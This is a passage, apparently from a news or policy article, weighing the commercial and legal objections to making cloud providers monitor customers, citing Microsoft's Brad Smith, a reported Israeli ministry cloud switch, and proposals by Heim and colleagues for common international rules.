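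The commercial objection is that customers will leave a provider that watches them. Smith told staff that trust in Microsoft's privacy protections has business value, and the Israeli ministry's reported plan to switch clouds shows how a customer might respond to enforcement. Foreign governments may be especially unwilling to rent from an American company that reports to Washington. Heim and colleagues reply that many countries would have to adopt the same rules, so that customers would gain little by moving. They don't work out how to achieve this, and they say the legal side needs much more study. Common rules for cloud companies would also do little to constrain an army that runs its own data centre, because it is both provider and customer.
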